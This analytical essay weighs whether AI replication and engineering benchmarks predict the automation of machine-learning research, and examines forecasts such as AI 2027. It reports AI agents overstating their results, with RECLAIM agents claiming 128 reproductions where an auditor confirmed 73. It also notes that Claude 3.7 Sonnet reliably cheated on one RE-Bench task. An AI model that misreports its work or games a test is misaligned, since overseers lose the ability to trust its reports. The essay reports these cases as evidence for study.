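Even in RECLAIM's Run tier, the best score is less than half of what Codex CLI agents reach on CORE-Bench OOD, although both tests supply the authors' code. Part of the gap must come from the models, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Part probably comes from the papers, since CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its builders could run, and RECLAIM has no such filter. No model here has a published score on both tests, so the two causes can't be separated. A strong closed model's score on the Run tier would help a good deal in separating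 them. It wouldn't settle how well agents handle unseen work, though, because all four agents were newer than the papers and may have learned from the released code.

### How RECLAIM's agents failed

Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average, so most agents stopped with plenty of compute left. The pattern was most extreme on the 12 papers with a 96-hour budget, where agents used 6% of their budget across 48 attempts and reproduced one result. These papers are the closest in RECLAIM to an AI company's long training runs, and a benchmark limited to experiments that need little compute would not have shown how badly the agents did on them.

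The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents mostly ran the paper's own main script. When they had to rebuild a component, they compared it with a figure in the paper before using GPU time on it.

The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the auditor confirmed 10, so at least three-quarters of its claims were wrong by the auditor's standard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

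A run cost $12 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66, counting failed runs. That is cheap compared with a researcher's time, provided that someone can tell which runs succeeded without redoing the work.

### Partial and full success

The stronger agents in RECLAIM at least partially reproduced many more papers than the weaker ones, but did not fully reproduce many more. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 reached at least a partial reproduction on 23 of 33 papers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22, compared with 9 for MiniMax-M2.7. Full reproduction rates ranged only from 15% to 27% across all four agents. A forecaster would therefore see a gap of 42 percentage points between MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2 if partial reproductions counted, but only 12 if they did not.

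To see how the two measures can come apart, suppose a replication requires ten steps and an agent completes each one with probability $r$, independently of the others. If every step carries equal weight, the average partial-credit score is $r$. The chance of completing the whole replication is

$$F = r^{10}.$$

| Reliability of each step (partial-credit score) | Full success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
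| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When reliability rises from 50% to 80%, the partial-credit score rises by 30 points, but the full-success rate rises by only 11. From 80% to 90%, the partial-credit score rises by 10 points and the full-success rate more than triples, from 11% to 35%. Someone who tracks only full success would see steady improvement in the underlying skill as a long period of almost no progress followed by a sudden rise. With partial credit alone, a reader might take a score of 90% to mean that nine out of ten papers were fully replicated, when the true number is between three and four.

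Working in logits doesn't remove the problem. When the partial-credit score rises from 80% to 90%, it gains 0.8 logits, while full success gains 1.5. A line fitted to one measure will therefore have the wrong slope for the other.

The conversion also depends on whether failures are concentrated in a few papers. If an agent completes every step on four papers out of five and none on the fifth, its partial-credit score and its full success rate are both 80%. If it instead fails a fifth of the steps on every paper, its score is still 80%, but its full success rate is zero. A forecaster can't calculate one measure from the other without data on individual papers.

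In the table, full success eventually catches up quickly. RECLAIM's agents show no sign of this yet, and even in logits the gap between MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2 is larger for partial results (1.8) than for full ones (0.7). One possible reason is that better agents are no better at one of the steps. If nine steps improve from 80% to 90% but the tenth stays at 50%, full success rises only from 7% to 19%, and it can't pass 50% however much the other nine improve.

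That obstacle may lie in the papers. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have anyone reproduce the papers by hand on the same machines, so they can't tell whether the agent made mistakes or whether the published numbers depend on a lucky random seed or particular hardware. They cite an earlier effort in which researchers reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. If the rate is similar for NeurIPS 2025 papers, the highest achievable score on the Reimplement tier is well below 100%, and a curve that assumes 100% is achievable will predict scores that are too high.

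The apparent stall could also be chance. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced nine papers and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced five. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 10, so a real gain of 25 or 30 points would be compatible with the data.

An older benchmark shows the gap between partial and full success more starkly. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 machine learning papers. The agent receives a research question, a rough description of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write and run the missing code, and draw a conclusion. The best agent, which used o3-mini, met 18% of the design requirements and 20% of the implementation requirements, and scored 21% for its conclusions. It got everything right, with code that ran, on 0.5% of tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the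 same agent software met 35% of the implementation requirements, but its full success rate was 0.4% because its design and conclusions were weaker than with o3-mini. Both models date from early 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

### Agreement with other tests

Agents appear much more capable on some replication benchmarks than on others. The table lists the best published result for each benchmark, including *ReplicationBench*, in which agents must reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers.

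| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Run the authors' code and answer questions | 100% | Opus 4.6 |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuild biological AI models from papers | 85% | GPT-5.6 Sol variant |
| RECLAIM, Run tier | Reproduce a fixed result with all materials | 41% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| RECLAIM, Reimplement tier | Reproduce a fixed result without code | 15% | Muse Spark 1.2 |
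| *ReplicationBench* | Reproduce astrophysics results | 22% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| EXP-Bench | Design, run and interpret an experiment | 0.5% | o3-mini |

The scores range from 0.5% to 100%, but no model appears twice, and the models' release dates span more than a year. Some of the low scores would surely be higher with current models. The scoring rules also differ. On *ReplicationBench*, a task may ask for several numbers and earns credit only if all of them are within the tolerance the paper's authors set. Each model had three attempts at each paper, and its best attempts scored well above its average, so the models could do many of the tasks but not reliably.

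ReproBAIT offers the most recent comparison between successive models. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran it on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 82% and an unreleased "railfree" variant of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%, a gain of about 0.2 logits. The card doesn't give the number of tasks. With 50 pass-or-fail tasks, a score near 85% would have a standard error of 5 points, so a 3-point gain would be little evidence of improvement.

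SecureBio saw larger gains on World-Class Bio, a test of expert knowledge, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 9 points higher than GPT-5.5. It described progress on agentic tasks as more incremental. At least in biology, then, progress on answering hard questions does not reliably predict progress on replication.

GPT-5.2-Codex improved on PaperBench without a matching gain on OpenAI's own code changes, which raised a similar doubt within machine learning. One such case is weak evidence, but comparisons like this matter because nearly all benchmark scores rise as models become more capable in general. Scores on two tests can therefore correlate closely over several years even if the tests have no particular skill in common. It would be more informative to compare models of similar general ability and check whether the ones that replicate papers unusually well are also unusually good at, say,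 debugging training runs.

To check whether replication scores track research engineering, a forecaster would use each model's general ability to predict its scores on a replication benchmark and a research-engineering test, then correlate the two sets of prediction errors. This needs perhaps 20 or 30 models with scores on both tests, and public results for PaperBench or RECLAIM cover far fewer. Until more models are tested, rising scores on both tests are mostly evidence that models are improving in general.

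### Effects on real work

The most direct evidence on real work comes from a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues. People tried to reproduce 20 machine learning and social science papers under a three-hour limit, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI agent. They took less than half as long with the agent, a statistically significant difference.

The true effect is probably larger, because one-fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the time limit before the person had finished, while every session with an agent finished in time. Suppose eight of ten people working alone take 100 minutes on average and the other two reach the limit at 180. The recorded average is 116 minutes, and if people with an agent take 58, the measured speed-up is twofold. If the two who ran out of time would have needed 300 minutes each, the average without an agent would be 140 minutes and the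 speed-up 2.4-fold.

The experiment shows that agents save people time on the kind of work that CORE-Bench tests, evidence that most benchmarks lack. It doesn't show that agents with higher scores save more time. Showing that would require at least two agents with clearly different scores, assigned to people at random. If an agent that scores 50% saves a quarter of the time and one that scores 95% saves half, a forecaster has some basis for estimating time savings from scores. If both save half, because people can easily take over where the weaker agent fails, the extra 45 points make little practical difference.

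Getting published code to run is also only part of a research engineer's job. If an engineer spends a fifth of the week on it, doing it twice as fast saves a tenth of the week. We would need a separate experiment to find out whether agents help as much with the rest of the job, such as designing a training run or finding out why one failed.

### Engineering on unpublished questions

Replication tasks can't show how an agent performs when nobody has published the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, which it couldn't have seen in training or found online. The researchers who wrote each submission then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

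One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its earlier data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate GPU credits.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a fault in OpenClaw itself, which the researchers fixed. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators before the experiments, nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors were impressed that the agents could use hundreds of GPU hours without trouble.

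The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after tests too small to settle anything. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no solution of this kind could work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts.

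AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses during the work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

To check whether the software or the model was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues gave the data question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. It found and used a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. But like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

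The evidence is limited to two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. Reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, because the papers were unfinished. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have ruled them out before review.

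"All the engineering" also needs qualifying. The agents chose their own experiments, so they could choose ones they were able to run. In RECLAIM the experiment was fixed in advance, and agents often failed even with the authors' code. The two results don't conflict, since the models also differed, but running an experiment of one's own choice is an easier test than running a prescribed one. A research engineer also has to keep to a budget and follow instructions, which the agents of Kirgis and colleagues did badly.

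### A prerequisite or the easier part

One view is that replication is a prerequisite for original research, because an agent that can't reproduce a result known to be obtainable has little chance of producing a trustworthy new one. Salunkhe and colleagues note that people describe reproduction this way when discussing AI systems that would improve themselves. *ReplicationBench* states a belief that faithful replication probably predicts how reliable an agent will be in real research. The agents' failures partly support this view. RECLAIM's agents stopped with most of their GPU time unused, and the Opus 4.8 agents left most of their model budget unused when working on original questions. A replication benchmark can therefore expose a weakness that also matters in original research.

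On the other reading, replication is the easier part because the answer is known. An agent that gets 71% where the paper reports 79.42% has evidence that something is wrong and can keep looking. RECLAIM's successful agents used published figures in this way to check the components they rebuilt. Original research has no such figure, so the agent must judge whether a poor result means a bug, a weak test or a bad idea, which is where the Opus 4.8 agents went wrong.

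*ReplicatorBench* tests agents on 39 published claims, of which 20 held up when human researchers tested them on new data and 19 did not. The agent has to find out which claims hold up, so matching the published result does not prove success. The agents designed and ran the analyses well but struggled to find suitable new data, which most replication benchmarks supply.

The two readings are compatible, and together they imply that a low replication score should move a forecast more than a high one. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 30% chance of being able to do a research engineer's job. Suppose also that 90% of models with that ability would pass some mark on a replication benchmark, and that 40% of models without it would pass as well. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the 30% to

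$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 49\%,$$

while a failure lowers it to about 7%. Now suppose the mark is much stricter, say full reproduction of most papers without the authors' code, so that 60% of able models and 10% of the others pass. A pass then raises the estimate to 72%, and a failure lowers it only to 16%. All these pass rates are invented, and estimating real ones would take models whose engineering ability someone has measured independently of any replication benchmark.

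## Going from engineering ability to automated machine learning research

A forecaster who trusts the benchmark trend and accepts that high scores go with engineering skill still has to estimate how long it takes to get from a high score to an AI system that can do the whole job. Past scores contain no data on this. The best-known attempt at this estimate is the "benchmarks and gaps" model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model extrapolates scores on one benchmark to a high level, then adds time for each difference between the benchmark and real work.

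### RE-Bench and its curve

The benchmark is RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks, such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. It tests optimisation, not replication, and the agent can check its score at any time. A score of 1 matches an expert solution, and higher scores are possible.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give median human scores of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. They left out two of the seven tasks, one because models could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. On the remaining five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest model score, about 0.6, counting the best of several attempts.

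They counted RE-Bench as saturated at a score of 1.5, their estimate of what the best human would average in eight hours. To estimate when AI would reach that score, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of about 2.0 (modeled as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25). The curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

The ceiling was an assumption, and a fairly generous one. The paper that introduced RE-Bench gives a range for the highest possible score on each task, and the midpoints of these ranges average 1.67 across all seven tasks. With a ceiling $L$, the distance in logits from the record to saturation is

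$$\ln\frac{1.5}{L-1.5} - \ln\frac{0.6}{L-0.6}.$$

This is 1.9 for a ceiling of 2.0 and 2.8 for a ceiling of 1.67, so at the same growth rate the lower ceiling would add about 40% to the wait. Lifland and Jurkovic report that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifts the date by only about half a year. The blogger and computational physicist titotal replies in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the shift is small because they tried only ceilings well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5.

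When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that RE-Bench scores were already close to their maximum. That can't be right, since about a tenth of human attempts scored above 1.22. Fitting a ceiling usually runs into this kind of problem, so forecasters have to assume a value instead.

### From saturation to a superhuman coder

The forecast's target was a "superhuman coder". A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition leaves out coming up with ideas and setting priorities, so even this milestone would automate only the engineering part of research.

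Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch each estimated how much progress separates a model that saturates RE-Bench from a superhuman coder. The table gives their median estimates in months of progress at the pace of 2024.

| Gap | What the AI must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects of about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
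| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The required number of agents at the required speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
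| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland expected a model that saturates RE-Bench to complete tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability, and the milestone required about 89 hours (both figures are the midpoints of his ranges on a logarithmic scale). The increase is five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months per doubling, close to the 18 months in the table.

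The feedback gap is an example of how the less certain estimates were made. Lifland guessed that losing repeated, scored attempts would set an agent back 1 to 18 months. He guessed that this step is 5% to 50% of the way to work that is very hard to evaluate, and that the earlier milestones would already have closed 50% to 90% of the gap. Combining the three guesses gave him a range of 0.8 to 45 months. FutureSearch's median estimate was three times his, partly because agents that rely on constant checking lose more when they have no score to check. On RE-Bench, agents had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

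A forecast based on PaperBench or RECLAIM would need much the same list. That list would certainly include the feedback gap, because a replicating agent can also check its work against the paper's published result.

### How much of the date came from the benchmark

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same distribution for the saturation date, with an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasting model gave a median of 2028 with Lifland's estimates and 2032 with FutureSearch's, so all of the four-year difference comes from their estimates for the period after saturation. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which argues for the slower view, also accepts the saturation date but disputes how close an AI that saturates the benchmark would be to coding in production.

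A rough budget for Lifland's forecast shows where the months come from.

| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench reaches 1.5 | 22 | Judgement, informed by the fitted curve |
| Time-horizon gap | 18 | METR's trend, with a doubling time adjusted by judgement |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | Trends in the price of AI, adjusted by judgement |
| Five other gaps | 17.6 | Mostly judgement |
| AI speeding up AI research | About −22 | Judgement |
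| Total | About 43 | |

The 22 months are titotal's figure for Lifland's median of 1.8 years. The saving in the fifth row follows from two of Lifland's assumptions: AI progress runs at about 1.1 times its 2024 pace when RE-Bench saturates, and at about 4.75 times when the superhuman coder arrives. If the pace rises exponentially from $v_0$ to $v_1$ as the gaps close, crossing a total gap of $G$ months takes

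$$T = \frac{G}{\ln(v_1/v_0)}\left(\frac{1}{v_0}-\frac{1}{v_1}\right),$$

or about 20 months instead of 42.5. Counting 43 months from April 2025 gives late 2028, and the full simulation had a median of December 2028.

Without the assumed speed-up, the benchmark step accounts for about a third of the total time. The speed-up removes about as much time as the benchmark step adds. It has a larger effect in the full simulation, because it also shortens the very long gaps in the tail of the distribution. When titotal removed the speed-up, Lifland's median became four years later.

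All the models had 2027 as one of the most likely years, although most of their medians were later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario was meant to show what its authors thought most likely, but he leaves open whether that means the median or the mode. The two can be years apart in distributions this skewed.

### titotal's critique and the reply

Reading the simulation code, titotal found no function that uses the RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster entered an interval for the saturation date by hand. Jurkovic's estimates peaked in mid to late 2025, earlier than the fitted curve's 80% interval, which ran from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed the estimates.

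Adjusting a fit by judgement is reasonable when the forecaster has information that the fit doesn't include. But Lifland and Jurkovic had written that the curve probably rose slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in early 2025, and this is a reason to move the date later. Although their write-up lists the intervals they used, a reader could easily have concluded that the curve produced the date.

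titotal also argues that the RE-Bench step has no reason to exist. The next step starts from METR's time horizons, which are known for today's models. Starting it at saturation means guessing what the horizon and the doubling time will be at some future date.

Another objection concerns the shape of the horizon trend. Lifland and Jurkovic gave 40% to 45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$, all the doublings together take

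$$T_0\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{T_0}{0.1} = 10\,T_0.$$

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's results still peaked in 2026. This is a serious fault in the simpler model, which extends time horizons to the superhuman coder. It matters less in the benchmarks and gaps model, where the horizon step covers about five doublings and the shortening cuts that step from 15 months to about 12.

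AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several points, including problems with how the model joined RE-Bench to the horizon step. A coding error titotal found had made the forecast nine months too early. The corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with some smaller improvements, moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland's May 2025 revision had already moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2095.

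The reply defends superexponential growth on the grounds that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a good argument that the trend must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible, but the forecast depends on when that happens, which the argument doesn't help to determine.

titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data if the forecaster has a plausible reason to ignore certain points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. AI Futures Notes agrees with this part of the critique, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what to do with so uncertain a model. titotal would not base decisions on it. The reply is that people have to make decisions that depend on the date anyway, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition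 alone. That seems right as long as readers can see which numbers are intuition.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* makes the more basic objection that people are bad at listing the abilities a job requires, so new gaps appear once AI has crossed the known ones. The reply given there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work. The model allows 5.5 months for overlooked gaps, which is far too little if the critic is right.

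### The models that replaced it

The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), relies on METR's time horizons and no longer uses RE-Bench. The old time-horizon model, with Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model forecast one in December 2031.

About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, but in practice each improvement is harder to find than the last. Revising parameter values, expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and including the computing power that experiments need each added about a year. AI Futures Project says such modelling changes moved its views more than new evidence did.

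The new model also makes predictions beyond coding. It first predicts an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff, and then a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human at research taste (choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results). The model estimates research taste from time horizons, a link that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, describes as a guess.

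In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that cut brings the date forward by about six months, so perhaps a third of his revision came from a new opinion about what a horizon means for real work.

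### The arithmetic of partial automation

How much does research speed up when AI can do only part of the work? Suppose AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s},$$

a formula known in computing as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
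| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

When AI does 40% of the work, even instant results can't make research overall more than 1.67 times as fast. At that stage, extending AI to more kinds of task helps much more than raising its score on the tasks it already does. The last few tasks to be automated matter most, because if AI works ten times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speed-up.

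The formula assumes that automation creates no new work. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, but people spend a tenth of the original time checking the results, the speed-up falls from 3.57 to 1/(0.2 + 0.08 + 0.1), or 2.6. RECLAIM's agents claimed far more reproductions than the auditor confirmed, so some checking would be necessary.

It also assumes that research always needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, a laboratory would do more of the tasks that AI had sped up, for instance by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about one. The Cobb–Douglas function, a common way to model this in economics, gives an overall speed-up of $s^f$. If AI does its tasks ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 2.5 instead of 1.56 when AI does 40% of the work, and 6.3 instead of 3.57 when it does 80%. The true figure probably lies between the two models' estimates, since faster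 coding can replace some careful planning but not all of it.

Limited computing power, however, reduces how much AI can speed up research. Suppose half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI doesn't shorten the wait. If AI does 80% of the remaining work ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.56 times as fast, because that work is 40% of the total. To more than double the project's speed, AI would have to shorten the wait, which it could do by designing smaller experiments or making the code more efficient.

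Lifland and Jurkovic make a similar adjustment. They suggest that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster once computing power becomes the bottleneck. They also assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so overall AI progress would be about 7.5% faster.

### Ruling out an engineer and ruling one in

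OpenAI's safety framework uses a narrower test, in which a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it matches a high-performing mid-career research engineer. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not meet this standard.

If a model badly fails a test that a competent engineer would pass, it isn't yet a substitute for the engineer, at least on that kind of work. This inference holds only if the model has suitable agent software and the tasks are solvable. A strong model can look weak when run with the wrong program, as Opus 4.5 did on CORE-Bench. Some of the problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A were unsolvable, and failing them isn't evidence that a model lacks ability.

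A model could pass every test in a system card and still be unable to handle the unclear requests, large unfamiliar codebases and problems with no published answer that are also part of a research engineer's job. When a test saturates, the developer can no longer rule out the "High" level, but the scores don't show that the model has reached it. A forecaster who treats the date the developer announces this as the date when AI equalled a research engineer will be too early, possibly by the full length of the gaps in Lifland's table.

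To confirm that a model has the ability, a developer would have to give it an engineer's actual work for several months and compare the results with those of human engineers. This requires data on how AI companies use their models.

### Measures of actual use

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They argue that benchmark results may not translate directly into productivity, because fitting AI into real work causes friction. They also argue that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and neglect choosing and developing research ideas.

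Several of their metrics would test a forecast like this one quite directly:

| Metric | What a forecaster could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | Whether AI speeds up research tasks |
| Researchers' time allocation | Which tasks people have stopped doing, and how much time they spend on checking |
| Researcher headcount | Whether a company needs fewer people for the same work |
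| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to computing power |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has taken over judgement as well as execution |

No single metric is enough to track automation. For example, a company might hire more researchers because AI has made each of them more valuable, so headcount would rise along with automation. But if benchmark scores kept rising for a year while time allocation, headcount and spending all stayed the same, a forecaster should conclude that the benchmark had stopped predicting automation.

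Company figures on AI-written code are easy to misread as measures of research speedup. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. If a researcher spends 30% of their time writing code and AI writes half of that code instantly, the formula above implies that the researcher works only 1.18 times as fast.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure, reporting in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if it is accurate, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast if Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed. The true speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower because people still supervise the work it does lead.

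*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not said at what level its metrics would trigger limits. The metrics therefore can't replace a capability threshold like OpenAI's, but forecasters can still check them.

AI Futures Project has begun to forecast from actual use as well. Its update for the second quarter of 2026 extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If uplift minus 1 doubles every $D$ months, going from the present uplift $U_0$ to the uplift $U_1$ of an automated coder takes

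$$D\,\log_2\frac{U_1-1}{U_0-1}\ \text{months}.$$

Kokotajlo uses a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20, which give 21 months. The result is very sensitive to the present uplift, estimates of which vary widely.

| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |
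| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |

METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The Anthropic figure is probably too high, since an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI Futures Project argues that a constant bias would barely affect the trend. But the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. The change of sample may account for some of the rise. Uplift is a better starting point than a benchmark score because it is much clearer what uplift an automated coder would need, but it is currently much harder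 to measure.

Naam's comparison of internal company data with the general trends, by contrast, points to slower progress.

### Where forecasters disagree

All the forecasts below, except perhaps the last, come from people who take benchmark progress into account. The forecasts are for different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
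|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| FutureSearch | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median 2033, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| AI academics | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |

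Clark's forecast implies much faster progress than the others, because his milestone also includes the research that an automated coder leaves to people. The academics' forecast predates most of the progress discussed here. The answers in that survey also depended heavily on wording, as AI Futures Project notes. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 2116.

It isn't clear whether Kokotajlo's and Lifland's early 2026 forecasts allow for a deliberate slowdown, such as a pause or new regulation. AI Futures Project first specified this in its next update, whose forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A slowdown would therefore delay the milestones without proving the newer forecasts wrong.

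The disagreement is only partly about benchmarks. FutureSearch and Lifland expected RE-Bench to saturate at the same time, and disagreed mainly about work without clear feedback and problems nobody had thought of. The forecasts also depend on the shape of the horizon trend. In December 2025, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen in recent models, the exponential curve gave 2030.

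Experts' past forecasts of benchmark scores give some idea of how far to trust them on the first step. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which ended the year at 81%. The record was 72% at the time of the forecast, so in logits the score rose about half as much as they expected. Some had reasoned that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecasts were too low, and by a larger margin. All these forecasts looked less than a year ahead and were about tests with a clear score, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting the gaps between a benchmark and a job.

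Forecasters also disagree about how long people will remain better than AI at choosing research questions and judging results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering but still had their papers rejected, which suggests that these skills may take longer to automate. But Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from the group P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, and these led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI improves at it. Both tests use questions with checkable answers, and they are evidence that AI can choose well between given options, which is easier than finding a good research question.
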